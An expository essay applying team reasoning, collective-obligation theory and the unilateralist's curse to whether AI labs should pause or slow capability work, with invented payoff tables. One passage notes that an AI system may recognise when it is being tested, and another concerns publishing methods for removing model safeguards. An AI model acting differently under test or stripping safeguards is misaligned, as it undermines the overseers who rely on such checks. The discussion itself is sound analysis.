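Even on Bacharach's theory, the reply deals only with the complaint about interests. People in the water almost certainly want the lifeboat to come, but people disagree about AI. Someone with a disease that faster research might cure could reasonably object if the field decided to wait, however carefully the researchers had weighed her interests against everyone else's. Customers also have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to hold back, because companies also do this to keep prices high.

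But researchers who continue their work do not ask outsiders for consent either. If it is wrong for the field to impose a delay on people who had no say, it is at least as wrong for a few companies to impose a risk of death on them. The lack of consent is therefore not an argument for speed, but it does affect what kind of restraint the field could defend. Outsiders can object to a temporary delay that researchers announce in public, and a government can overrule it. A secret agreement might lower the risk just as much, but the people it affects could not challenge it.

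## What the best joint plan for the field would be

Researchers who thought of the whole field as "we" would still have to decide what they wanted for it. Almost any plan would be worse for some of them than for others. A company that leads the race gives up more by slowing down than one that trails, and people who already work on safety might give up nothing. The researchers would need a rule for weighing these gains and losses before they could call one plan the best.

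### The highest average, or something for everyone

Suppose the field consists of three equal groups, and each can guarantee itself a payoff of 2 whatever the other two do. They have two plans to choose from:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5.3 |
| **Plan B** | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 |

Plan A has the higher average, so a team that wants to maximise the average should adopt it. But the third group would do better by refusing to take part. A team that aims for *mutual advantage*, which requires every member to gain, would therefore rule out Plan A and adopt Plan B.

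In favor of averaging, Gold points out that it can explain why one member might become a martyr for the good of the rest. The philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism, which allows the same kind of sacrifice, neglects the separateness of persons. Sugden (2014), in *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, draws a related distinction between wanting each member to benefit and wanting to benefit the team as a single entity. He thinks the first intention is cooperative in a way that the second is not.

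*Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games* (Karpus and Radzvilas, 2017) raises a more technical problem. Payoffs record how strongly a player prefers some outcomes to others, but their unit is arbitrary, as it is for temperature. Tripling all the third group's payoffs therefore leaves its preferences unchanged, but it gives Plan B the higher average. Plan B's payoffs become 5, 5 and 12, which average 7.3, while Plan A still averages 5.3. Averaging makes sense only if a point is worth the same to everyone. That may be reasonable for sums of money, but AI researchers would have to compare salaries with the pleasure of discovery and the chance of staying alive. Mutual advantage avoids the problem here because the third group's guaranteed payoff also triples, to 6, so the group still loses under Plan A and gains under Plan B.

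Sugden requires a joint plan to give everyone more than they could guarantee themselves. He also requires that when some members do their parts, they benefit from the others doing theirs. In his example, three drivers with shovels are trapped by a snowdrift. Clearing a way out takes 6 points of effort, shared equally among those who dig, and is worth 4 points to each driver. If all three dig, each ends up with 2. If two dig while the third waits, the diggers get 1 each and the third gets 4. Both plans average 2 per driver and give everyone more than the 0 they could guarantee by waiting. But the second plan does not benefit everyone mutually, because the diggers gain nothing from the third driver's part in it.

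This condition matters for the four laboratories in the earlier example, each of which can guarantee itself −4 by going fast. If one goes fast and three go slowly, the slow ones get −3 each, which is better than −4. But the fast laboratory contributes nothing to them, so the only mutually beneficial plan is for all four to go slowly.

Several plans can pass this test. Sugden does not rank them, but Karpus and Radzvilas do. They measure how far a plan takes each member from a starting point towards the best outcome she could get, and score the plan by the member who gets the smallest fraction of the way. (They discuss several starting points, of which the guaranteed payoff is the closest to Sugden's.) Suppose 8 is the most that any of the three groups could get from any plan. Plan B takes the first two groups from 2 to 5, half of the way to 8, and the third from 2 to 4, a third of the way,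 so it scores one third. A Plan C that gave the groups 6, 6 and 3 would have a higher average than Plan B but would score only one sixth.

Both versions depend heavily on what a member can guarantee herself. If rival companies might cause a catastrophe that she cannot prevent, she can guarantee herself very little. Almost any plan that lowers the risk then counts as a gain for her, even one that gives nearly all the profits to someone else. Sugden suggests that minimum standards of fairness could be added to his definition, but does not develop the idea.

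Karpus and Radzvilas conclude that no plan is mutually advantageous for a group if even one member is indifferent between all the outcomes. Among thousands of researchers, somebody will always have nothing to gain. Mutual advantage therefore seems a more realistic aim for a handful of companies than for all the individual researchers in the field.

### Different jobs for different people

Whichever rule the field used, the best plan would probably not be for everyone to stop. Suppose three companies can each do one of four things: build more capable systems, do safety research, develop ways to verify what other companies are training, or hold back by running their existing systems without improving them. That makes 64 joint plans. Here are five of them, with invented figures:

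| Joint plan | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three build | 10% |
| All three work on verification | 8% |
| All three hold back | 6% |
| All three do safety research | 5% |
| One does safety research, one works on verification, one holds back | 3% |

If all three hold back, a company outside the group may eventually build the dangerous systems, and nobody will have learned how to make them safe. If all three do safety research, none of them can check that the others have stopped building. Dividing the work deals with both problems. The companies would still have to agree on who does which job, but one of them probably has the best safety team, and that company would do the safety research.

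People who followed the economist John Roemer's theory of *Kantian optimisation* would not arrive at this plan. In the theory's simplest form, each person does what she would most like everyone to do. In another version, people can start from different levels of activity, and each asks whether she would like everyone to change theirs by the same proportion. If one company has 600 people building more capable systems and another has 200, each might prefer that every company halve its number, leaving these two with 300 and 100.

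Roemer's approach is attractive because people can follow it without thinking of themselves as a team. It suits problems like overfishing, where everybody does too much of the same thing. But it compares only plans in which everyone changes their action in the same way, so it has the same gap as the question "what if everyone did that?". In the table, the best such plan is for all three companies to do safety research, with a risk of 5 per cent.

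A joint plan can have conditions as well as different parts. In game theory, when players move in turn, a "strategy" is a set of instructions covering every situation a player might face. One instruction might be to pause unless an outside company is racing ahead.

Suppose there is an even chance that an outsider is racing in secret. If the field carries on, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent whether or not the outsider is racing. If the field pauses, the risk is 4 per cent when the outsider is not racing and 12 per cent when it is. Always pausing gives an average risk of 8 per cent, while pausing only when the outsider is not racing gives 7 per cent. The conditional plan is better, but it needs people who can find out what the outsider is doing. If their reports are wrong more than a quarter of the time, the field would do better to ignore them and always pause.

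### When researchers disagree about the risk

Everyone in these examples agrees about the numbers, but real researchers do not. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts saw one another's reasons and revised their estimates. Assuming that organisations carried on as they were, the experts on average gave a 21.5 per cent chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, and a 16.6 per cent chance that racing between developers or states would.

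These numbers are estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, not of extinction, and the experts could count either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants gave roughly a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction this century. The expert panel was also broader than the field, so its answers are only indirect evidence of what AI researchers think.

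The study suggests that many experts see value in measures well short of stopping. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changed. With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, only five remained above 10 per cent.

People who want the same thing can still favor different plans if they estimate the risk differently. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 points. Slowing down would halve the risk but lose 1 point in delayed benefits, while stopping would remove nine tenths of the risk but lose 4 points. The table shows each plan's expected loss, so lower numbers are better.

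| Estimated risk if the field carries on | Carry on | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 3% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

With these figures, carrying on is best if the risk is below 2 per cent, stopping is best if it is above 7.5 per cent, and slowing down is best in between. Three researchers with the estimates in the table would each favour a different plan.

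A researcher's estimate of the risk also does not determine her preferred pace by itself. If she thought delay was twice as harmful, perhaps because she expects AI to find cures for common diseases, she would carry on at a risk of 3 per cent and merely slow down at 10 per cent.

The researchers could settle the disagreement by averaging their three estimates. The mean is about 4.7 per cent, and at that level of risk slowing down is the best plan. But it is unclear whether averaging would make this *their* plan. The researcher who puts the risk at 1 per cent does not think slowing down is best, so she cannot accept Gold and Sugden's premise that it is.

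Sugden's later version requires less agreement. Members need reason to believe that a plan benefits each of them and that the others will do their parts, but the plan does not have to be the best available. He compares this to the informal rules about who gives way on the roads. Traffic engineers might be able to design better rules, but drivers who follow the existing ones are still cooperating for mutual benefit.

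By this weaker standard, the researcher who would rather stop could accept slowing down as a plan that benefits her, since she prefers it to carrying on. The most optimistic researcher could not, because she thinks slowing down would leave her half a point worse off. If the other two announced it as the whole field's plan, they would be claiming support she had not given. They could more honestly call it a plan for the people who accept it, but it would then have to work without her.

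Conditions might help persuade the optimist to join the plan. The three could agree to carry on for now and slow down if AI systems failed a particular safety test. The optimist would expect the systems to pass, so she would expect to give up very little. If they failed, she might well revise her estimate and want to slow down herself. The pessimist would expect them to fail, so she would expect to get some of what she wanted.

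This works only if they trust the test, which is hard when an AI system may be able to tell it is being tested. It also works only for disagreements about facts. No test result will reconcile two researchers who both put the risk at 10 per cent but disagree about whether the benefits are worth it.

### When one person can act for everyone

Slowing down takes many people, but a researcher can do some things alone, such as publishing a way she has discovered to remove an AI model's safeguards. She needs nobody's permission, and she cannot take the method back once others have copied it. Even a field that agreed on its aims would have to decide how to handle such discoveries.

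*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why leaving the decision to each person's judgment goes wrong. Suppose five researchers have all found the same method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each cares only about the common good, but has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging that publication would be good. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41 per cent. With ten researchers it would be about 65 per cent.

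This is the *unilateralist's curse*. The outcome depends on whichever of the five is most enthusiastic about publishing, even though their average judgment may be sensible. It can happen without anyone being selfish or biased in favour of publishing.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a decision of this kind in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium atoms could start an explosive chain reaction. At first he vowed to tell no one. After war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether speaking up was a mistake.

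"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a *principle of conformity*, under which a person acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel out the curse. One way to do this is to discuss the decision with the others, but people may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes telling the others about a discovery is itself dangerous.

A researcher who cannot consult anyone can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that publishing is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each of the five researchers judges correctly nine times out of ten in either case. A researcher who thinks publication is good would ordinarily be 90 per cent confident. But her decision makes a difference only if the other four have decided against publishing. In that case, four judgments oppose hers, and the chance that she is right is only about one in 700. So she should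 not publish, even though she has not heard from the others.

The adjustment depends on the size of the group. In one model by Bostrom and colleagues, the value of an act and people's errors about it both have a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act if she estimates the value to be above zero. That threshold rises to 0.54 for each person when two people could act, and to 1 when four could.

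The field could also adopt a rule about how many people must approve a publication. Returning to the five researchers who are right nine times out of ten:

| Approvals needed out of five | Chance of publishing a harmful method | Chance of withholding a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring one more person's agreement cuts the chance of a harmful publication from 41 to 8 per cent, while preventing almost no good ones. Requiring everyone's agreement is as bad as requiring no one else's, but it blocks good publications instead of allowing harmful ones. Bostrom and colleagues include such cases in the unilateralist's curse, because one person can spoil a good initiative as easily as start a bad one. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.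 A pause that needed all five leading AI companies would have the same problem. If each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the pause was harmful, at least one would refuse 41 per cent of the time, and the pause would fail.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that society often deals with the curse without anyone having to think about it. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later testing exists to catch them. Entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people think are worthless, and the economy gains from the few that work. He thinks individuals need to worry about the curse mainly where such protections are missing, which is most likely with new technologies, weak regulation and small chances of disaster. He gives future AI, but not the AI of 2016, as an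 example of all three together.

If he is right, a field with good outside review would need less conformity from its members. A researcher could submit a questionable method to reviewers who had the power to stop it, just as the chemist passes the drug on. Review that happens only after publication comes too late for a method that people can copy.

The online post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a harder objection, though its title would be the wrong lesson to draw. Lone dissenters have often brought about progress that most of their contemporaries opposed. According to the post, Bostrom and colleagues admitted in a 2013 draft of their paper that their principle might imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. The published version leaves Galileo out but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American government history of the Vietnam War,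 as an example of someone who did good by acting alone.

The table supports requiring a second approval, which would block very few good acts, but its figures hold only if people make their mistakes independently. Galileo's opponents had learned much the same doctrines and answered to the same Church, so their agreement was weak evidence that he was wrong. Researchers at one AI company also share a culture, and often a financial interest in its success. If four of them oppose publishing evidence that the company's product is dangerous, a fifth who disagrees has much less reason to defer to them than she would if the one-in-700 figure applied. She would learn more by asking someone who works elsewhere.

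## What to do when others may not take part

A plan that would be best if everyone followed it can do harm if only some people do. Suppose A and B lead research teams at two rival companies. Each has to decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to carry on making AI systems more capable or hold back. If both hold back, they have time to make the systems safe. If only one does, the more careless team takes the lead. These invented payoffs describe their situation:

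| | B: holds back | B: carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A: holds back** | 3, 3 | −3, 4 |
| **A: carries on** | 4, −3 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a team reasoner wants the highest average payoff for the pair. The average is 3 if both hold back, 1 if neither does, and 0.5 if only one does. It is therefore best for both to hold back, but one holding back alone is worse than neither doing so.

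In the simple version of the theory, A can conclude that she should hold back only if it is common knowledge that she and B both identify with the pair. In practice, she may think of the two of them as "we" without knowing whether he does. Bacharach, Sugden and Regan (1980, *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*) each propose a rule for someone in her position.

### Allowing for the chance that others fail

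Bacharach's rule is *circumspect team reasoning*. A circumspect team reasoner knows that some members may not team reason, so she picks the plan that is best for the group given the chance that each member fails to follow it. Gold and Sugden write this out as a calculation. Let *w* be the chance that any one member team reasons, independently of the others, and suppose that anyone who does not team reason carries on. If the plan is for team reasoners to hold back, there are three possible results:

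| Who team reasons | Chance | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both | *w*² | 3 |
| Only one | 2*w*(1 − *w*) | 0.5 |
| Neither | (1 − *w*)² | 1 |

Multiplying each payoff by its chance and adding the results gives 1 − *w* + 3*w*² for the plan of restraint. If the plan is for both to carry on, the average is certain to be 1. Restraint is therefore the better plan when 3*w*² is greater than *w*, or when *w* is above one third. It is worth 1.25 if *w* is 0.5, but only 0.92 if *w* is 0.2.

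If A is a circumspect team reasoner, she may hold back and later discover that B carried on. Gold calls this being "suckered". If *w* is 0.5, it happens half the time that A holds back. By Bacharach's standard, holding back was still not a mistake, just as a good bet is not a mistake when it loses.

It is hard to see how A could know *w*. Bacharach thought that a person who comes to see a problem as "ours" also gets some sense of how likely others are to see it that way. Gold and Sugden report that in one-off prisoner's dilemmas for money, 40 to 50 per cent of people typically cooperate. That would be enough here if all of them were team reasoning, but some are probably just being kind. Bacharach noted that *w* is the product of two chances, the chance that a person identifies with the group and the chance that, if she does, this leads her to team reason. If each is 55 per cent, *w* is about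 30 per cent.

Two team reasoners may also have different estimates of *w*. If A puts it at 0.5 and B puts it at 0.2, she holds back and he carries on, which is the worst result for the pair even though both reasoned as members of it. Gold and Sugden's formal version rules this out by assuming that the best plan is common knowledge among those who team reason. They compare these people to members of an underground political organisation who each know only a few others but have all sworn the same oath.

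The threshold of one third is also odd because the calculation includes cases in which A is not team reasoning, though she knows that she is. If she leaves those out, the plan is worth 3*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*), which is more than 1 when *w* is above one fifth. If *w* is a quarter, A would want them both to follow the plan, and so would B if he were team reasoning, but by Bacharach's calculation they should carry on. The difference comes from the case in which A fails to team reason and B, following the plan, holds back alone. A pair choosing a policy in advance would have to count that case, which is a reason to prefer the higher threshold.

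### Finding out who is willing

A could instead try to find out whether B is willing. This is the basic idea of Regan's *cooperative utilitarianism*. A person who follows it is ready to work with whoever else is willing. She identifies those people, finds out how everyone else will behave, works out the best plan for the willing given that behaviour, and does her part in it. Regan thinks the economist Roy Harrod suggested a similar idea in a neglected passage of an earlier article.

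If A and B are both willing and find this out, they both hold back and average 3. Otherwise both carry on and average 1. If each is willing with probability *w*, the average result is 1 + 2*w*², which is 1.5 when *w* is 0.5, compared with 1.25 under Bacharach's rule. Finding out helps because it saves half a point whenever only one of them is willing. In this example, the average gain is largest when *w* is 0.5, where it is a quarter of a point, so A should not give up more than that to find out. Regan accepts that the benefit of coordinating sometimes does not justify following even a simplified version of his theory.

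In *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, a review of Regan's book, Sobel (2010) observes that Regan deals only with "fully objective" theories, in which a person's obligations depend on her situation and not on her beliefs about it. If A inquires carefully but wrongly concludes that B is unwilling to cooperate, she has failed to do what the theory requires, though nobody could blame her. Bacharach's rule is for someone who knows only how likely others are to team reason. He also described a version for people who know which members will not team reason, but thought it less general because people often don't know this.

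Knowing who is unwilling can change the plan. Suppose that a pause by ten laboratories does no good unless at least eight join, and three have made it clear that they won't. The other seven should therefore not pause. Their best plan might be to do more safety research, or to develop ways of checking what the three are training. Regan contrasts his view with ordinary utilitarianism, in which each person treats everyone else's behaviour as a given, like the winds and the tides. Someone who follows Regan's view treats only the behaviour of the unwilling this way.

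Regan calls a theory *adaptable* if the people who follow it, however many there are, are certain to produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. According to the blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), some theories fail this test when only one person follows them, because they require her to do what would be best if everyone did it. A researcher who held back because it would be best if everyone did might make things worse if the others carried on. Someone who follows Regan's theory and finds nobody to work with does the most good she can alone. Regan quotes Colin Strang's remark that when a lifeboat takes two people to launch, "the lone volunteer can only stand and wait".

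It is hard to identify the willing, because whether A should count B as willing depends on whether B will cooperate with A, which depends on whether B counts A as willing, and so on. Jonathan Harrison dismissed Harrod's version of the idea as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan replies with a long procedure in which each person checks the others' earlier steps and drops anyone whose reasoning has gone wrong. A participant does not need to know in advance what the remaining people will do, only that each will act on their own conclusion about the best plan. This reply shows that the theory is consistent, but Regan concedes that the procedure would be very difficult to apply in most cases.

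Two willing people may each think the other is unwilling. If A and B make this mistake, both carry on, and neither could improve the result by changing course alone. Whiff and Poof are in the same position when neither pushes his button.

Regan would also not count B as available if B wanted to help but misunderstood the situation. Suppose a laboratory director wants to avoid a catastrophe as much as A does, but is wrongly convinced that racing is the safest course. A therefore has to take his behaviour as given, unless she can change his mind.

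### Acting only with assurance

Sugden's team reasoner, unlike Bacharach's, does not bet on whether others will take part. Gold and Sugden call his version *mutually assured team reasoning*. A does her part only if she has reason to believe that B identifies with the pair, accepts its aim, and endorses and acts on this same kind of reasoning. She must also have reason to believe that he has reason to believe the same about her, and so on. A has reason to believe something, in this sense, if she can infer it from what she already accepts. This is different from giving it a high enough probability, so A has no threshold, such as one third, to meet.

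If A and B have faced the same choice many times and both have always held back, each has reason to expect the other to hold back again. Gold and Sugden use the example of giving directions to strangers. A person who sees that people generally do this has reason to think that others will do their parts. The first attempt at restraint in AI would have no such record.

With the payoffs above, Regan's and Sugden's rules usually lead to the same action, because holding back alone does more harm than good. They differ when one person's restraint would help even if the other took advantage of it. Suppose that a team holding back alone gets −1 instead of −3, so the average for the pair is 1.5. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but one-sided restraint is now better for the pair than none. The table shows what A should do under each rule:

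| What A knows or believes | Bacharach | Regan | Sugden |
|---|---|---|---|
| She and B have full assurance about each other | hold back | hold back | hold back |
| B has an even chance of team reasoning; lone restraint averages 0.5 | hold back | find out first | carry on |
| B will carry on; lone restraint averages 0.5 | carry on | carry on | carry on |
| B will carry on; lone restraint averages 1.5 | hold back | hold back | carry on |

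In the last row, A holds back under Bacharach's and Regan's rules even though she knows that B is free riding, so she gets −1 instead of 1. Sugden's requirement of mutual advantage does not allow this.

Which rule suits an AI researcher depends on why she wants restraint. If she wants fewer people to die, a rival profiting from her sacrifice is not a good reason to let the risk rise, even if that is unfair. She could hold back to reduce deaths even if Sugden would not call it cooperation.

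Still, there is a practical case for conditional restraint. If B knows that A will hold back whatever he does, he gets 3 by joining her or 4 by carrying on. If he knows that she will hold back only when she can see that he is doing so, he gets 3 by holding back or 1 by carrying on. A researcher who cares only about the total harm might do more good by refusing to hold back unless her rivals do too, as long as they believe her and she can tell what they are doing.

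### From two teams to ten laboratories

Doubt about whether others will take part matters more in a larger group. Suppose again that a pause among ten laboratories works only if at least eight hold back, and that each laboratory holds back independently with the same probability. If that probability is 0.9, the pause works about 93 per cent of the time. If it is 0.7, the pause works only about 38 per cent of the time, even though seven of the ten hold back on average.

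Suppose the result is worth 3 if the pause works, 0.5 if it falls short, and 1 if everyone carries on. A circumspect team reasoner should favour the pause if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of working. To reach that threshold, each laboratory must hold back with a probability of about 0.62, compared with one third when there were only two teams.

Real laboratories would probably not decide independently, since they follow the same news and watch one another. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and each laboratory holds back with probability 0.9 in good times and 0.5 in bad times. The average is still 0.7, but the pause now works 49 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent if the laboratories decided independently. Shared conditions can also make the pause less likely to work. If the probabilities are 1 and 0.8, the average is 0.9, and the pause works 84 per cent of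 the time, compared with 93 per cent if the laboratories decided independently.

### Improving the odds

On Bacharach's account, talking to people can change how they see a situation. In an example Gold and Sugden quote from his notes, someone asks "Would you like to dance?" and so gets another person to think of something they could do together. Similarly, a researcher who asks her counterpart at another company what "we" should do about a dangerous method might make him more likely to see it as a shared problem.

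It is harder to learn from conversation who is already willing. Suppose A gives B a 30 per cent chance of team reasoning, which is slightly too low for her to hold back. If everyone would claim to favour restraint, willing or not, she learns nothing when B does. If all willing people but only half of unwilling people would make that claim, hearing it from B should raise her estimate to 46 per cent. If B goes further and lets outsiders inspect his team's work, which perhaps all willing people but only one in ten of all unwilling people would do, her estimate should rise to 81 per cent.

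A *conditional pledge* binds its signers only once enough others have signed. Gold and Sugden compare Sugden's version of team reasoning to an international treaty that comes into force when a certain number of countries have ratified it. A person can commit herself to reasoning in this way without waiting for anyone else, but the commitment requires nothing of her until she is assured that others have made it too.

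Laboratories could also use such a pledge directly. Suppose each of the ten is willing to hold back with probability 0.7. If the willing ones hold back and hope that enough others do the same, the result is worth 1.46 on average. If they instead sign a pledge that takes effect at eight signatures, the average rises to 1.77, because when too few sign, everyone carries on, which is worth 1 instead of 0.5. If the probability is 0.6, holding back and hoping is worth 0.92, which is less than carrying on, while the pledge is still worth 1.33. A willing laboratory can therefore sign without first estimating how many others will.

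These figures assume that everyone who signs keeps the pledge. In a prisoner's dilemma, each signatory would do better for itself by breaking it, so the pledge works only if signatories team reason, keep their promises on principle, or face a penalty for breaking them.

The figures also assume that every willing laboratory signs. A laboratory that expects eight others to sign may prefer to stay out and benefit from their pause, and if several think this way, too few will sign. Requiring all ten signatures would remove that temptation, because any refusal would prevent the pause. But if each laboratory is willing with probability 0.7, the chance that all ten would sign is less than 3 per cent.

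Someone also has to collect the signatures and publish the count. Otherwise, two people who will each act only if the other does might both wait indefinitely.

Once a pledge takes effect, verification can make cheating less tempting. In the original game, B gains 1 point by secretly carrying on while A holds back. Suppose that with probability *d* A finds out in time to carry on as well, leaving them both with 1. B's expected payoff from cheating is then 4 − 3*d*. If *d* is above one third, that is less than the 3 he gets by holding back. Fairly unreliable inspection could therefore deter B even if he cares only about his own payoff, provided that he expects A to hold back. It would not deter him if A found out only after he had gained a lead that she could not reverse.

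Willing people may still fail if they do not know which plan they are following. In *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions*, Tamminga and Duijf study groups whose members design and publicly adopt a plan. They work out when such a plan successfully coordinates the members' actions and how adopting it publicly changes the context in which individuals act.

Suppose A and B agree that one of them should do safety research and the other verification, but it does not matter who does which. If each picks at random, they will choose the same job half the time. A public plan that assigns the jobs solves this problem, even if neither learns anything new about the risk or the other's motives.

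Regan points out that precedent can sometimes serve the same purpose. If two people need to do different things and manage it once by luck, each can repeat what they did the first time. But a precedent helps only if both remember it and expect each other to follow it, and there may be none for a new kind of danger.

### If A is already sure of B

Browne objected that if A has good enough assurance about B, she may no longer need to think as a member of a team. This may well be true if A knows what B will do.

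But A may have learned only that B shares her aim. Suppose she wants the highest average for the pair but reasons alone, taking his behaviour as given. Let *w* now be the chance that he shares this aim. With the original payoffs, if she expects people who share the aim to hold back, holding back is worth 3*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) and carrying on is worth 0.5*w* + (1 − *w*). Holding back is better when *w* is above one sixth. But if she expects nobody to hold back, holding back is worth 0.5 and carrying on is worth 1, so she should carry on however high *w* is.

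When *w* is above one sixth, "those who share the aim hold back" and "nobody holds back" are therefore both self-consistent, because the best reply for A and for B is to follow whichever pattern they expect. Even if *w* is 1, so that each is certain the other cares only about the pair, they are in a version of Hi-Lo and cannot choose between the two patterns by best-reply reasoning.

Team reasoning can, because A compares them as plans for the pair. If *w* is above one third, she chooses restraint. If it is between one sixth and one third, she carries on, even though holding back would be her best reply to team reasoners who held back.

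Regan argues that agreements can be useful to people who are ready to cooperate, but cannot replace that readiness. In his view, people often keep an agreement only because they expect the others to keep it, and think the others expect the same of them. If A and B share the same aim but both break their agreement, each may have done the best thing given what the other did.

Browne's objection is therefore strongest when A has evidence of what B will do, such as inspections or a long record of restraint. Before a field has tried holding back together, its members probably know much more about one another's worries than about what each would do. If they succeeded a few times, they could begin to rely on that experience, and fewer of them would need to ask what "we" should do.

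## Whether the field has a duty, and what it asks of one researcher

A researcher can use team reasoning to work out her part in a plan, whether the plan is good or bad. Whether she *ought* to do her part is a moral question, and it seems to depend on whether the field as a whole ought to carry out the plan. A company can have duties because its directors can consider what it should do and then tell its staff to do it. The field of AI research has no directors, no votes and no list of members, so if it continued work that it ought to stop, it is unclear who would have broken a duty.

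Philosophers call a group with its own procedure for making decisions a *group agent*. In *Group Duties*, Collins (2020) sets three conditions for being one: each member is committed to abiding by the procedure, each has some input into it, and each can act as the group when she carries out its decisions. A laboratory probably meets these conditions, but the field does not, because no procedure binds both a researcher in London and one in Beijing.

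### A duty that two people share

Agnetha and Benny, the neighbours in Blomberg and Petersson's example of a burning building, are not a group agent either. They cannot communicate, and they can save any children only if they both choose the same room. They would save two children in one room and one in the other. Blomberg and Petersson think it still makes sense to tell the pair, "You must save the two children!" Neither neighbour can do this alone, so the duty, which Blomberg and Petersson call a *collective obligation*, falls on both together.

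Suppose both neighbours run to the room with one child. Each chose correctly given what the other did, like Whiff and Poof when neither pushes his button. If each neighbour's only duty was to respond in the best way to what the other did, neither did anything wrong. But they saved one child when they could have saved two, and it seems natural to say they should have done better.

According to Blomberg and Petersson, several people ought to do something together if and only if:

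1. it leads to the morally best outcome available to them;
2. they are able to do it together in that situation;
3. each of them is able, in that situation, to see the problem from the group's point of view, to team reason about it, and to recognise this as something they could do together.

The third condition concerns what people can think, whether or not they do. Blomberg and Petersson compare it to keeping a promise. Someone who forgets a promise has still broken it, even though she cannot remember it at will.

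More surprisingly, they hold that a pair can have a collective obligation when neither member has a duty to contribute. Suppose each neighbour knows that the other is too weak-willed to help. Going alone to the two children would achieve nothing, so neither has a duty to go. In a nastier version, both neighbours are racists who would refuse to help because of the children's skin colour, and each knows this about the other. Each could truthfully say that going alone would have been pointless. It would be absurd if this excused them both, and a duty they hold together explains why it doesn't.

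The theory is less convincing when only one of the pair is at fault. If Agnetha runs to the two children and Benny does not, Blomberg and Petersson say that she has done nothing wrong but that she and Benny together have. They think she could fittingly feel guilty as a member of the pair. A researcher who resigned as part of a plan that nobody else followed would be in the same position. It is not obvious what this adds to saying that only Benny was to blame.

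Frank Hindriks objects to the second condition. He argues that if Agnetha refuses to help, Benny cannot do his part, so the pair cannot save the children and have no duty to. Blomberg and Petersson reply that her refusal takes away his opportunity but not his ability. A pianist and a flautist are able to play a duet even when neither wants to. The same distinction applies when an executive says that the industry "cannot" pause because rivals would refuse. That claim is about what the companies are willing to do, and if they share a duty to pause, their unwillingness doesn't cancel it.

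### Whether each person must think as "we"

Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Collective Moral Obligations*, agrees that people can share a duty without forming a group agent, but she connects the duty more closely to how each of them should reason. In her view, they have a collective obligation precisely when each of them ought to reason as "we". If they carelessly fail to consider acting together despite good evidence that it is best, they make a moral mistake.

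One of Schwenkenbecher's examples comes from Perth, Australia, where a man became trapped between a train and the platform in August 2014. Dozens of commuters freed him by pushing the 20-tonne train away from him. Schwenkenbecher imagines how a commuter might have reasoned alone. The commuter's push is unnecessary if enough others push and useless if too few do. It makes a difference only if it happens to tip the balance, which is unlikely. If everyone on the platform reasoned this way, the man would stay trapped.

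This sounds a lot like "someone else will do it", but the commuter gives up too soon. Suppose 30 of 50 people have to push, and each of the other 49 pushes with probability 0.6. The chance that exactly 29 of them push, so that her push frees him, is about 11 per cent. An 11 per cent chance of saving a life is easily worth a minute's effort. Even if each of the others pushes with probability only 0.3, the chance that her push frees him is about one in 65,000. If the man has 40 years left to live, that is worth about five hours of his life on average. A commuter who cared about him could therefore reason purely as an individual and still push.

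The individual calculation is much less encouraging for AI researchers. Suppose a plan needs 300 of 1,000 researchers to hold back, and each of the others does so with probability 0.1. The chance that one more researcher's choice decides whether the plan succeeds is practically zero, while she might lose her career by holding back. She would find a reason to take part only by asking what the thousand could do together.

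Blomberg and Petersson deny that each person must ask this. If Agnetha knew that Benny was on his way to the two children, she could join him without thinking as "we", and if she knew that he would never help, thinking that way would be pointless. They seem right about both cases, but an AI researcher is rarely so sure of her colleagues. Schwenkenbecher argues that what people ought to do depends on the evidence a conscientious person would have, so people should look for that evidence and provide it by letting others know they are willing. A researcher could do both long before she knew whether a plan would succeed.

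### Whether only agents can have duties

Other philosophers think that only agents, whether individuals or organised groups, can have duties. Holly Lawford-Smith argues that having a duty requires being able to try, and that only a single agent can try to do something. Blomberg and Petersson reply that two people can try to do something together if each tries to do her part.

Collins's argument is harder to answer. Dogs and babies have no duties, and the best explanation is that they cannot make decisions for moral reasons. An unorganised crowd on a beach cannot either. The people in it have beliefs and make decisions, but the crowd has none of its own. Collins thinks that saying the crowd ought to rescue a drowning swimmer is a misleading way of describing what each person ought to do.

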